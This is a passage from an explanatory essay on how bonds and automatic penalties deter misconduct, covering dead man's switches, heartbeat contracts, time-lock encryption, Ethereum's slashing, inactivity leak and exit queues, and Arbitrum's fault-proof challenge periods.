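A dead man's switch deters an attack only if the opponent knows about it before deciding whether to attack and cannot turn it off. Suppose that taking an exchange offline destroys a trader's bond. The threat can't deter a trader who learns of it only after taking the exchange offline. If the trader knows beforehand but can disable the switch, they can do that first and then attack without losing the bond.

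The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system did not meet the condition of being known. George Shultz, the US secretary of state when Perimeter came into service, heard nothing about it from Moscow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator of the time, as saying that his own side had never told him either. Hoffman calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake, and so did Yarynich.

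Thompson gave KPBS three reasons for the secrecy. The Soviet military was secretive by habit, and an enemy who knew about the system would have a better chance of disabling, tricking or destroying it. The third reason was that, in his view, the system was mainly meant to restrain Soviet leaders, which it could do without the enemy knowing about it. A leader with ten minutes to decide whether a radar warning was real could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true. Thompson thinks the system made the world safer overall. He and Hoffman can both be right, because a secret switch can reassure its owner without deterring anyone else.

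Thompson's second reason shows that the two conditions conflict, since every detail that makes a threat believable also helps an attacker plan. A designer can announce that the switch exists and keep some of its parts secret, as Britain does with its submarines. A designer can hide much less in software on a public blockchain. Anyone can read the contract that holds the bond, so the trader certainly knows about the switch, but the switch must also withstand a trader who has studied every line.

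### Heartbeat contracts

In the software version, a smart contract replaces the bunker. The trader deposits the $1.5 million bond in the contract, and every day at noon the exchange sends it a short signed message called the heartbeat. The contract checks the signature, records the time and restarts a countdown. Each message carries a new number, so nobody can restart the countdown by resending an old one. If the countdown runs out, the contract burns the bond. If the trading agreement ends without trouble, the exchange signs a release and the trader gets the money back.

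This makes forfeiture the default instead of return, so silencing the exchange is self-defeating. The same mechanism can pay the bond to cheated buyers, or pass a company's funds to a successor if the director disappears. The penalty can also be gradual, as in Ethereum's inactivity leak, which slowly drains the bonds of inactive validators.

A smart contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction, so somebody has to call it after the countdown ends. Designers can let anyone make the call and pay the caller a small share of the bond. To escape the penalty, the trader then has to stop everyone who wants the reward from making the call, or block transactions on the whole network.

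### Time-lock encryption

A time lock needs no living operator. It encrypts a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a long computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described the classic method in 1996. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and hides the decryption key behind the number

2^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing an enormous power of 2 by n. The sender knows p and q and can therefore take a shortcut, first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). Everyone else has to start from 2 and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers sharing the work finish hardly any sooner than one. On a machine that does 10 million squarings a second, a delay of thirty days requires t to be about 26 trillion.

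For the bond, the exchange would sign a transaction at the outset that burns the $1.5 million, lock the transaction behind a computation that takes longer than the trading agreement lasts, and give out copies. An honest trader gets the bond back before anyone can finish the computation, so the transaction has nothing to burn. If the trader destroys the exchange, nobody can return the bond, and whoever finishes the computation can publish the transaction and burn the money.

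The clock is crude, since a machine twice as fast opens a thirty-day lock in fifteen days. The lock never opens if nobody runs the computation, and anyone who can factor n can skip the wait. Some blockchains offer a simpler tool for moving money, a signed transaction that nodes reject before a set date. Encryption is still needed when the contents must stay secret until then, for example if they are evidence of the fraud.

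### False triggers

The designer of a heartbeat contract has to decide how much silence to tolerate. Suppose the exchange misses 1 per cent of its daily heartbeats for innocent reasons, such as a power cut or a sick clerk, and each miss is independent. A switch that fires after a single miss is useless, because its chance of getting through a year without firing by mistake is 0.99^365, or about 2.6 per cent.

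Two misses in a row are much rarer. The chance for any two consecutive days is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A year has 364 such pairs, so the yearly chance is about 3.6 per cent. (Runs of three or more misses contain overlapping pairs, so the exact figure is nearer 3.5.) Waiting for three misses lowers the chance about a hundredfold, to about 0.04 per cent.

| Misses in a row before the switch fires | Yearly chance of a false trigger | Expected yearly loss on a $1.5 million bond | Silence that goes unpunished |
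|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | $1.46 million | Just under 1 day |
| 2 | 3.6% | $54,000 | Just under 2 days |
| 3 | 0.036% | $540 | Just under 3 days |

Each additional missed heartbeat the switch allows gives the offender another day. The bond stays locked during that time, so the trader cannot take it, but an attack could end before the switch fires. Under the three-miss rule, a trader could knock out the exchange on Monday afternoon, ship the empty crates on Tuesday, collect the $1 million on Wednesday and let the exchange recover in time for Thursday's heartbeat. The exchange would then have to prove the fraud in the ordinary way, perhaps without its records. If the switch also alerts other institutions to freeze the trader's accounts, each extra day gives the trader more time to empty them.

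The reassuring numbers in the table also assume that misses are independent, which they are not in real outages. A flood, a fire or a broken undersea cable stops the heartbeat for days. An exchange that never misses a day at random but suffers one seven-day outage every two years still has an average miss rate of about 1 per cent. Yet the two-miss switch and the three-miss switch would both fire by mistake once every two years, at an average cost of $750,000 a year. Only a limit of eight misses or more would prevent this, and it would give the offender more than a week before the switch fired. Before setting the limit, a designer therefore needs to know how long outages last, which the average miss rate does not show.

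Perimeter's designers reduced false triggers in two ways that a contract can partly copy. They kept the system off outside a crisis. If the exchange arms the two-miss switch for only thirty days a year, the chance of a false trigger from independent misses falls to about 0.3 per cent, although someone must then anticipate the trouble in time to arm it. The designers also required both silence and evidence of explosions. This worked because a nuclear attack always produces light, radiation and shock. An intruder in the exchange's computers produces no such evidence, so a contract that required a second sign of attack might never trigger.

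### When the attacker keeps the heartbeat going

All of this assumes that the attacker wants to silence the operator. An attacker who captures the operator can avoid the penalty by keeping the heartbeat going. Malware on the exchange's computer can sign the daily message, or a kidnapper can force the clerk to sign it, and the contract will accept the signature either way. Perimeter had the same weakness in principle. In Thompson's description, it shut itself off if it could still reach the defence ministries, so a convincing imitation of their reply would have disarmed it.

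If stealing the heartbeat key costs $50,000 and works half the time, the required bond returns to $2.1 million, as in the original example. Keeping the heartbeat key separate from the key that releases the bond is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a single theft lets the trader both stop the switch from triggering and collect the money. Three other remedies partly help.

Suppose five people in different places each send a heartbeat, and the contract burns the bond if any one of them misses two days in a row. The trader must then capture all five. If each attempt works half the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only about 3 per cent of the time, and the ordinary bond of $1.1 million is enough again. But five people also make five times as many innocent mistakes, which raises the chance of a false trigger to about one in six a year if the misses are independent. Any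 one of the five can also destroy the bond out of spite. Requiring at least three people to fall silent before the bond burns nearly eliminates both problems. However, the trader then needs to capture only three of the five, which at the same odds works half the time, so the exchange is no better off than with a single holder.

The clerk could have a duress signal, a second code that looks like an ordinary heartbeat but sets off the penalty. This helps against a kidnapper who cannot tell the codes apart. On a public blockchain, the kidnapper can read the contract, see that it accepts two kinds of message and demand to know which is which. The clerk could instead send both codes to a private monitor, who passes on real heartbeats and withholds duress signals, but the kidnapper could then capture the monitor too. A duress signal does not help against malware, because the clerk does not know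 that anything is wrong.

A security chip can sign messages without revealing its key, so a thief cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. However, whoever holds the chip can still make it sign. Requiring a passphrase stops a thief who has only the chip, but not one who can also force someone who knows the passphrase to give it up.

Rationing the heartbeats helps more than hiding their source. The exchange could load the chip with thirty heartbeats at a time and have its directors meet in person each month to approve the next thirty. Someone who captured the clerk and the chip could then keep the switch from triggering for at most a month. If the trading agreement had more than a month left, the contract would burn the bond before the trader could recover it. This gives an honest trader one more way to lose $1.5 million, because the contract would also burn the bond if a snowstorm kept the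 directors from approving more heartbeats in time.

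## Ethereum's automatic penalties: slashing and the inactivity leak

A heartbeat contract burns a bond without waiting for an official, but it depends on the validators who run its blockchain. A trader who controlled enough of them could keep the burning transaction out of every block. Ethereum therefore has two automatic penalties that reduce validators' own bonds. Slashing punishes contradictory messages, and the inactivity leak punishes silence while the chain cannot finalise blocks.

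According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), active validators' bonds totalled 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, or 35.9 per cent of the supply. Since the Pectra upgrade of May 2025, a single validator's bond can range from the original 32 ETH to 2,048 ETH.

### Three offences and how to prove them

Ethereum divides time into slots of twelve seconds and epochs of 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. In each slot, the protocol picks one validator to propose a block. Every validator also votes once per epoch, naming the latest block it has seen and linking two checkpoints, which are blocks that mark the start of an epoch. The source is a checkpoint the validators have already agreed on, and the target is a later one for them to agree on next.

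Only validators can lose a bond through slashing, and only for three acts, which *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, lists:

- **A double proposal** is two different blocks signed for the same slot.
- **A double vote** is two different votes for the same target epoch.
- **A surround vote** is a vote whose source and target enclose those of another. A vote from epoch 10 to epoch 20 surrounds a vote from epoch 12 to epoch 13.

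The proof of a slashable offence is always two contradictory messages signed by the same validator. A node can verify it by checking both signatures and comparing the contents, so these offences, unlike the trader's empty warehouse, need no oracle. But slashing doesn't punish a validator for ignoring other people's transactions, because that produces no contradictory messages. The proof also depends on a secure signature scheme, since anyone able to forge signatures could fabricate a contradiction.

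Any node that sees the two messages can pass them on, and any proposer can put them in a block. Under the current rules in Ethereum's *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, the proposer earns 1/4,096 of the offender's effective balance, roughly the bond rounded to whole ETH. The code also provides for a separate reward to whoever finds the evidence, but Ethereum doesn't use it. *Slashing*, a chapter of Ben Edgington's online book at eth2book.info, explains that a proposer could copy the report and claim that reward. Finding the evidence therefore depends on volunteers, although one is enough.

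An attacker with a minority of the stake would find it hard to suppress the proof, because one honest proposer is enough to include it, provided that the other validators build on that proposer's block. If the attacker holds 40 per cent, its chance of controlling every proposer for the next ten slots, or two minutes, is about 1 in 10,000. A mass slashing takes a little longer because a block has room for just one proof of contradictory votes. Each proof can cover everyone who signed the same pair of votes in a slot, but only about 1/32 of the validators vote in each slot. Slashing attackers who double-voted throughout an epoch would therefore take at least 32 blocks, or about six and a half minutes.

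### What a slashed validator loses

Once the proof is in a block, every node applies the same steps:

1. It deducts an initial penalty of 1/4,096 of the effective balance, which is 0.0078 ETH for a 32 ETH validator. Before Pectra the fraction was 1/32, or 1 ETH.
2. It puts the validator in the queue to leave, and locks the rest of the bond for at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days.
3. It ignores the validator's votes during the wait and charges the usual small penalty for missing them. With 43.8 million ETH staked, this adds up to about 0.05 ETH.
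4. Halfway through the wait, it charges a correlation penalty that depends on how many others offended at about the same time.

If B is the validator's effective balance, S the stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T the total active stake, the correlation penalty is

min(B, 3BS/T).

When the network slashes 1 per cent of all stake, a 32 ETH validator loses 3 × 0.01 × 32 = 0.96 ETH. When it slashes a third, the formula gives 3 × 1/3 × 32 = 32 ETH, the whole bond. Adding the other penalties gives these totals, assuming the stake of September 2026 throughout:

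| Stake slashed in the same period | Loss before Pectra | Loss since Pectra |
|---|---|---|
| This validator alone | 1.05 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
| 1% | 1.05 ETH | 1.02 ETH |
| 10% | 10.05 ETH | 9.66 ETH |
| One third | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

The old rule rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH, so when 1 per cent of all stake was slashed, a penalty of 0.96 ETH became zero. The Pectra upgrade removed most of that rounding when it cut the initial penalty. It reduced the penalty for an isolated mistake by about 94 per cent and left the penalty for a large attack almost unchanged.

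Two researchers who sign as mike and barnabé (2023) made the case for the cut in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*. Under the old fraction, a 2,048 ETH validator would have lost 64 ETH at once for a single mistake, which would have discouraged operators from merging their many small validators. The researchers regarded the correlation penalty as the main guarantee of security and the initial penalty as dispensable. They also proposed making the correlation penalty grow with the square of the slashed share, but Electra keeps it proportional. Edgington had gone further and wanted to abolish the initial penalty, because in practice it had only punished small operators for setting up their machines badly. The initial penalty is now small, and the proposer's reward is the same size, so an operator who owns both the offending validator and the one that reports it gets the money back.

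The correlation penalty treats a lone contradiction as an accident and many contradictions as an attack. It works for attacks that need many validators, but much less well for an offence that is profitable with only one.

### Who has been slashed

By February 2024, the network had slashed 414 of the roughly 1,174,000 validators that had ever made a deposit, or 0.035 per cent, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*. Consensys, which runs validators itself, knew of no deliberate case. According to eth2book.info, the usual cause is an operator running the same keys on two machines, often so that one can take over if the other fails. Both machines then vote, and sooner or later their votes conflict.

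Edgington notes one exception, a proposer who attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks from specialist builders to proposers. In April 2023 this proposer tricked the relay into revealing a block's contents early, then signed a different block that took about $25 million from trading bots, according to US prosecutors. The network slashed the validator for the double proposal. The initial penalty was 1 ETH, and the validator's entire 32 ETH bond was worth less than $60,000 at the time. The gain G in the deterrence condition was therefore more than 400 times the bond B, even though the enforcer worked as designed.

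The slashing of 40 validators on 10 September 2025, which AMBCrypto ranked among Ethereum's largest mass slashings since 2022, is an ordinary example. The validators used SSV Network, a system for splitting one validator's key among several operators. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), one validator was slashed at 11:51 UTC, and SSV's monitors detected the slashing of 39 more at 13:17. SSV reached the 39 validators' owner, the staking company Ankr, at 13:38. Ankr shut its operators down seven minutes later, but the penalties had already taken effect. Ankr later confirmed that staff doing maintenance had started a parallel copy of the validators outside SSV. SSV has an interest in clearing its own software, but Ankr's admission is good evidence for the cause of the larger incident. The cause of the first slashing was less certain, because SSV's logs contained only one of the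 two contradictory votes and SSV was still waiting for details from that validator's owner.

CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that one of the 40 validators lost 0.3 ETH, then about $1,300, and extrapolates to more than $52,000 for the group. That total is probably too high if the validators were of the ordinary 32 ETH size, because under the current rules 40 such validators would lose roughly $10,000 in total over the 36 days.

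Two incidents in 2026 involved no slashable offence. In April, a corrupted database stopped a group of validators run by an operator for the staking service Lido. The operator's *Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident* (2026) reports no slashing and a repayment of 0.9778 ETH for missed rewards. In October, the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing thousands of validators because their rewards had gone to an unexpected address. Jones (2026), in *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident*, describes potential losses but no theft of the bonds themselves. A validator may send its rewards to any address, so the redirection alone broke no slashing rule, even if it was theft.

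All of this is solid evidence that slashing catches careless operators quickly and without anyone's permission. We can infer little from it about a coordinated attack, because nobody has yet tried one with close to a third of the stake.

### Why reversing a final block costs a third of the stake

The case for slashing validators for such an attack rests on a theorem called accountable safety. Virgil Griffith and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published it in 2017 with Casper FFG, the voting scheme Ethereum uses to make blocks final. The theorem states that if two conflicting blocks both become final, validators with at least a third of the stake must have broken a slashing rule, and their signatures identify them.

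In a slightly simplified version of the scheme, a checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two thirds of the stake vote for the same link to it from an earlier justified checkpoint. It becomes final when validators with two thirds of the stake then vote for a link from it to the next checkpoint. The proof repeatedly uses the fact that two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake must share at least one third of it, because their holdings add up to four thirds.

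Suppose checkpoint A is final at epoch 100, which means two thirds of the stake voted for a link from A to a checkpoint at epoch 101. There are two ways another checkpoint, B, could also become final on a conflicting branch at epoch 100 or later.

B's branch may have its own justified checkpoint at epoch 100 or 101. If it does, two thirds of the stake voted for one target in that epoch and two thirds voted for another. At least a third of the stake therefore voted for both targets, which is a double vote.

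Otherwise B's branch must have skipped both epochs, with a link from, say, epoch 98 to epoch 103. Two thirds of the stake voted for that link too, so at least a third signed both a vote from 98 to 103 and a vote from 100 to 101, which is a surround vote. There is no other way to reach B, so the attackers always leave evidence.

At September 2026 staking levels, a third of the stake is 14.6 million ETH, and the correlation penalty takes all of it. An attacker of this size can't escape the penalty by being unable to pay, as the trader might, because the protocol already holds the bond. But the theorem shows only that the validators are liable. Someone still has to get the proof into a block before the validators withdraw their bonds, which is one reason Ethereum makes them wait to withdraw.

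The penalty also may not fall on the attacker, because the protocol takes the bond behind the key regardless of who used it. If a thief attacked with signing keys stolen from several large operators, the protocol would burn other people's money, and the deterrence condition would again depend on what the theft cost.

A slashing on this scale would also disrupt the chain. The slashed validators' votes stop counting at once, but their stake stays in the total until they leave, so the remaining honest validators could not reach the two thirds needed to finalize blocks. The protocol could also keep choosing slashed validators to propose blocks that other nodes then reject, leaving up to a third of slots empty. The draft rules in Ethereum's *Gloas -- The Beacon Chain* prevent this by no longer choosing slashed validators as proposers. Developers plan to try the upgrade containing Gloas on a test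 network on 15 December 2026, and had set no date for the main network by late November, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Ethereum already has a mechanism for restoring the two-thirds majority, the inactivity leak.

### The inactivity leak

If validators holding more than a third of the stake stop voting, the chain cannot finalise anything, even though nobody has signed contradictory messages. The inactivity leak begins after more than four epochs without a finalised checkpoint. eth2book.info's *Inactivity leak* gives the rules, which the Electra upgrade leaves unchanged.

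Every validator has an inactivity score. In each epoch of a leak, a missing or wrong vote adds 4 to the score and a correct, timely one subtracts 1, down to a minimum of zero. Outside a leak, the score also falls by 16 per epoch. If s is the score and B the effective balance, the penalty in each epoch is

sB / (4 × 2²⁴).

A validator that is silent from the start has a score of 4n after n epochs, so epoch n costs it n/2²⁴ of its balance. The sum of the numbers from 1 to n is about n²/2, which makes the total loss about n²/2²⁵ of the balance while the loss is small. As the balance shrinks, so does the drain, and what remains is approximately

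B₀ · exp(−n²/2²⁵),

where B₀ is the starting balance. The leak hardly hurts at first. By mike and barnabé's figures, a silent 32 ETH validator loses 0.0157 ETH in a leak of 128 epochs, a little over half a day, and 1 ETH in a leak of 1,024 epochs, about four and a half days.

Suppose validators holding 40 per cent of the stake stop voting. The other 60 per cent keep their balances, so they hold two thirds of the remaining stake once the silent validators' holdings have shrunk from 40 to 30 per cent of the original total. At that point, each silent validator has three quarters of its bond left. Setting exp(−n²/2²⁵) = 0.75 gives n = √(2²⁵ × ln(4/3)), or about 3,100 epochs. The chain can therefore finalise blocks again after just under 14 days.

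| Stake that goes dark | Loss of each silent validator before finality returns | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7% | 7 days |
| 40% | 25% | 14 days |
| 50% | 50% | 21 days |
| 60% | 67% | 27 days |

The network also ejects validators whose effective balance falls to 16 ETH. In Edgington's simulation, a silent 32 ETH validator was ejected after 4,686 epochs, almost three weeks, which he treats as a rough upper limit on the time to recovery. The formula is probably a better guide for a very large outage today, because ejected validators leave through a queue that admits only 256 ETH per epoch, and the leak continues while they wait.

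Each node calculates the inactivity leak's deductions from the blocks it has, as part of its normal bookkeeping, so nobody has to report the silent validators, judge them or sign an order against them. The chain needs some validators to keep proposing blocks, but any will do, and it doesn't need many. If validators with 99 per cent of the stake went offline, the remaining 1 per cent would still produce a block about every twenty minutes, and the missing validators' bonds would drain.

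The gradual drain also handles false alarms better than a heartbeat contract's all-or-nothing switch. A validator whose machine breaks for a week while the rest of the network is healthy pays only the small ordinary penalties. Even during a leak, a validator that votes correctly at least 80 per cent of the time keeps its inactivity score near zero. The main network's first leak happened on 12 May 2023, when finality was late for nine epochs. It cost a silent validator with 32 ETH less than 0.0003 ETH.

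The inactivity leak penalises offline validators whether they are offenders or victims. Suppose an attacker with 30 per cent of the stake keeps another 45 per cent offline. After 18 days the validators still online can finalise blocks again, but the total stake has shrunk and the attacker's share has risen to 36 per cent, enough to block finality at will. Ethereum pays no rewards for votes during a leak, partly to make such an attack less attractive. The difficulty of keeping so many validators offline for that long is a better protection.

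A long leak also limits how long accountable safety holds. If a broken network splits the validators into two equal halves, each half regards the other as silent and drains its stake on its own copy of the chain. After about three weeks, both halves finalise conflicting blocks, although no validator has signed contradictory votes. The theorem no longer applies because it assumes a single agreed total stake, and the two sides now have different totals. Ethereum's designers accepted this outcome for any fault that people cannot repair within a few weeks.

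### What a third, a half or two thirds of the stake can do

Anyone with slightly more than a third of the stake can halt finality fairly cheaply by staying silent. At 34 per cent, the halt lasts about four and a half days and costs the attacker 3 per cent of the bond, or about 440,000 ETH at the current stake. Blocks continue to appear during the halt, so the trader's contract would still run, but services that wait for finality before releasing money would have to stop or risk releasing it without finality.

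An attacker with more than half of the stake can outvote the other validators on which block comes next, and so discard every block that carries a slashing proof or the transaction that burns the trader's bond. It can also turn the inactivity leak against honest validators by leaving their votes out of its blocks, because the protocol then counts them as inactive and drains their stake. Starting from 51 per cent, the attacker would hold two thirds of the stake after about three weeks.

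An attacker with two thirds of the stake can finalise the censored chain immediately. It can then break the slashing rules and keep the proofs out of blocks until it can withdraw its bonds. No penalty inside the protocol can stop this, because the penalties run on blocks that the attacker chooses. The attacker still can't spend anyone else's assets, because every node checks signatures and rejects a block with an invalid one.

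### A fork coordinated by users

The remaining penalty comes from outside the protocol. Users, exchanges and node operators can agree to install software that abandons the attacker's chain and continues on another branch, with the attacker's bonds deleted. The attacker's votes cannot prevent this, because stake only determines which blocks count under the rules, and each person chooses which rules to run.

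The argument for relying on such a fork is that it makes an attack less rewarding. An attacker with two thirds of the stake controls a chain that everyone may leave, and its coins may be worth little once they do. To try again, the attacker must buy another two thirds of the stake on the new chain. If the attackers signed conflicting votes, users can check the signatures themselves, without trusting anyone's account of events, and delete exactly the bonds that the protocol would have taken.

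Censorship leaves no such proof. A slashing proof that never reaches a block looks the same as one that arrived late, so users would have to decide from indirect evidence whether the majority was suppressing it. Enforcement would again depend on people, who would have to do all four jobs quickly. Somebody must notice, enough people must agree on who is guilty, and developers must write and distribute the software. An attacker can try to influence each of these people, or flood the channels they use to talk. The largest exchanges and the issuers of dollar-backed tokens would have disproportionate influence, since a branch on which they refuse to honour deposits is not worth much. The community could also use its power to delete bonds by agreement against somebody who is merely unpopular.

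Buterin argued in 2023 that Ethereum's users should reserve this remedy for failures of the chain itself, and that applications should not count on a fork to rescue them. That is a serious limit for the cheated buyers in the trader's case, because nobody would fork Ethereum over their $1.5 million, although they would benefit if users forked for some larger reason.

Ethereum's users have coordinated a fork against an offender once, before Ethereum had validators or bonds. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and drained about 3.6 million ETH. Most of the community installed software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, which still exists. The episode shows that a user-coordinated fork can take back a large sum,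 but this one took more than a month and succeeded largely because The DAO's own rules stopped the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks.

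## Withdrawal delays and challenge periods on Ethereum, Cosmos and Arbitrum

Blockchains now deliberately impose waits like the one that delayed The DAO's thief, because a bond deters nothing if its owner can withdraw it before anyone proves the breach. *EIP-7922* (Kalinin, Neuder and Pai, 2025), a proposal to change Ethereum's rules, describes how a validator could avoid the penalty if the network let it leave immediately. The validator could sign two conflicting blocks, publish one, withdraw its bond and only then release the other. The two signatures would still prove the offence, but there would be no bond left to slash.

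### How long the wait must be

The wait must be longer than the time it takes to notice the breach, plus the time to prove it, plus the longest time the offender can keep the proof off the chain. These times add up because the offender can let the exchange finish its proof before starting to block it.

Suppose the trader's $1.5 million bond is locked in a contract on Ethereum. Buyers open the empty crates three days after delivery, the exchange needs one more day to assemble the signed records, and the trader can keep a transaction out of every block for seven days. The bond must then stay locked for more than eleven days after the last delivery. If the contract releases it after ten, the trader can start blocking on day four and withdraw on day ten, so the bond is gone when the proof arrives on day eleven. At a capital cost of 5 per cent a year, locking the bond for eleven days costs an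 honest trader about $2,300, which is cheap compared with posting a larger bond.

Detection time is the hardest of these to estimate, because some buyers leave crates unopened for months. If half of the frauds that the exchange would eventually catch are discovered only after the bond has been withdrawn, the effective chance of detection falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the smallest sufficient bond doubles to $2.2 million. The validator in the example from Kalinin and colleagues is a harder case, because it chooses when to release the second block. It can outlast any finite wait, so blockchains also need a rule for evidence that arrives late.

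### Leaving Cosmos and leaving Ethereum

Cosmos is a family of blockchains built on Tendermint, a voting system that makes a block final once validators with more than two thirds of the stake vote for it. On the main chain, the Cosmos Hub, withdrawing a bond takes 21 days. During this unbonding period, the bond earns nothing and the chain can still slash it. The wait is the same regardless of how many validators are leaving.

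Ethereum limits how fast validators can leave. They exit through a queue that releases 256 ETH per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day, then wait another 256 epochs, about 27 hours, before they can withdraw. If the queue is empty, a lone validator can withdraw in little more than a day. But validators with a third of the stake, the share that must cheat to finalise two conflicting blocks, would need more than eight months to withdraw it all at September 2026 levels. The proposal *EIP-8061* (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025) mentions a loophole that lets stake exit through a second queue, meant for merging validators. Using both queues would cut the eight months to about three.

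Cosmos therefore holds a lone cheat's stake for longer than Ethereum does, but Ethereum holds the stake of a large conspiracy for longer. Ethereum's exit queue follows the same reasoning as its correlation penalty, which treats a lone offence as minor. Kalinin and colleagues trace the queue's original speed to a rule of thumb that a tenth of the stake should take about a month to leave, so that the security behind a final block declines slowly.

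### Old keys and long-range attacks

A validator's signing key still works after the validator has withdrawn its bond. If validators who once held more than two thirds of the stake have all left, they, or somebody who has bought their old keys, can sign a different history starting from a block when they were still validators. *STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on the economics of slashing, points out that the rules would treat this history as final, and that the real chain cannot slash people who have already withdrawn. The attack costs only the price of the keys, which their owners have little reason to guard. A computer that accepted the false history might have no record of the trader's bond.

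Waiting periods alone do not stop this long-range attack, because validators can eventually withdraw their bonds. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) proves that a proof-of-stake protocol cannot reliably resist even a simple version of the attack without cryptography that depends on time. Examples include signing keys that validators destroy after use and computations that take a known minimum time, such as the repeated squaring in a time lock.

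In Ethereum and Tendermint, a node that has been online all along ignores any rival history that branches off too far back. A node that is new or has been offline for a long time cannot tell which history came first, so its operator must give it a recent checkpoint from a trusted source. This requirement is called weak subjectivity, and the weak subjectivity period is how old the checkpoint can be and still be safe. According to *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023), weak subjectivity makes long-range attacks on Ethereum impossible, assuming that newcomers can get an honest checkpoint.

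An attacker who takes over the website from which an operator downloads checkpoints can supply a false one, and an attacker who keeps a node offline for long enough forces its operator to find a new checkpoint. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), the paper behind Ethereum's voting scheme, assumed that nodes would catch up every one or two months. D'Amato and Elowsson put the period at about 15.7 days under current rules, and their proposal would shorten it to seven.

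### MetaMask's mass exit

On 30 September 2026, MetaMask announced the withdrawal of about 17,000 validators with 523,000 ETH in bonds, worth $1.4 billion (Harrison, 2026, *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*). The redirected rewards came from only 18 validators and totalled less than $1,000.

The queue grew from around 200,000 ETH to over 700,000 ETH in a day, and the wait grew from three and a half days to almost two weeks. Both waits follow from the fixed rate of 57,600 ETH a day. MetaMask's ETH accounted for about nine days of the queue, and anybody who joined behind it had to wait those nine days, whatever their reason for leaving.

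Thompson (2026), in *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity*, reports that the exit queue peaked at about 851,000 ETH on 2 October and stood at 786,000 ETH three days later. At the fixed exit rate, the queue should have fallen by about 173,000 ETH over those three days, so if the figures are right, validators with more than 100,000 ETH in total joined after the peak. The article is partly machine-generated, but its figures fit both the rate limit and Harrison's account.

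The queue worked as designed, since half a million ETH could not leave at once and the network kept running. But the delay that keeps an offender's money within reach also puts victims of key theft at risk. An Ethereum validator cannot replace its signing key, so an operator who suspects a leak has to withdraw. If a thief does have the key, they can still sign contradictory votes and get the bond slashed until the withdrawal is complete.

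Kalinin and colleagues wanted to let the queue use spare capacity from quieter weeks. In their example, an operator with 3 per cent of the validators waits more than eight days to leave even if nobody else has left for the past thirteen. Their proposal has stalled, but D'Amato and Elowsson's is in the draft rules for the next upgrade, including Ethereum's *Gloas -- Weak Subjectivity Guide*. At September's stake it would let out about 1,300 ETH per epoch, and MetaMask's validators would have cleared the queue in under two days instead of nine. D'Amato and Elowsson argue that long queues hurt small stakers most, because large services can keep reserves or issue tradable tokens against locked ETH. Under their proposal, a third of the stake could leave in about seven weeks, or four if it also used the merging queue. An attacker would have to keep a node offline for only a week before its operator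 needed a new checkpoint.

### Accepting results unless somebody objects

Ethereum is slow and expensive because every node repeats every computation. An optimistic rollup avoids this repetition by running transactions elsewhere and posting only the data and results to Ethereum, which accepts the results unless somebody disputes them within about a week. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three largest optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in February 2025.

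The week matters when money leaves. If a proposer, the participant who posts results, falsely claims that it owns everyone's deposits and nobody objects, Ethereum pays out. An objector needs a way to convince Ethereum without making it rerun everything, and a fault proof (or fraud proof) does this by narrowing the dispute to one instruction. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, the technical guide to the rollup's current system, describes the steps:

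1. The proposer posts a result with a bond of 3,600 ETH. The claim includes a fingerprint of the list of intermediate results after every block, which commits the proposer to each entry without printing the list.
2. A challenger who has computed a different result posts a rival claim, also with a bond. A contract on Ethereum now holds two histories that start the same and end differently.
3. The two sides reveal what their histories contain at the midpoint. If they agree there, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They then split that half, and so on. At most 26 halvings reduce 67 million blocks to one.
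4. They repeat the game inside that block. Another 19 halvings find a batch of about 8.4 million instructions, and 23 more find a single instruction. Each side posts 555 ETH to play the first of these rounds and 79 ETH to play the second.
5. The two sides now agree on the state of the machine before the instruction and disagree on the state after it. The contract on Ethereum executes the instruction and sees who is right.
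6. The loser has no moves left. Once the correct claim has gone uncontested for a total of 6.4 days, anyone can have the contract confirm it.

The search takes at most 68 halvings, enough to cover about 300 billion billion instructions, and Ethereum runs only one of those instructions.

Every move is a transaction that an attacker can delay. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the system, therefore derives a version of the sizing rule. The challenge period must cover the longest total censorship (the paper allows about a week) plus the several hours that an honest party needs for its moves. Arbitrum's actual setting of 6.4 days is too short if an attacker can censor for a full seven.

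### How BoLD bounds delay

Arbitrum's earlier system settled disputes one-on-one, and each party could be in only one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues show how attackers could use this to delay withdrawals. One attacker backs a false result and the rest back the true one. The first attacker then faces each accomplice before anyone honest, and each accomplice loses as slowly as the time limit allows. With N attackers, the delay is roughly 2N challenge periods at a cost of N bonds, so ten attackers could hold up withdrawals for about four months. Arbitrum therefore let only parties on a list of known participants take part.

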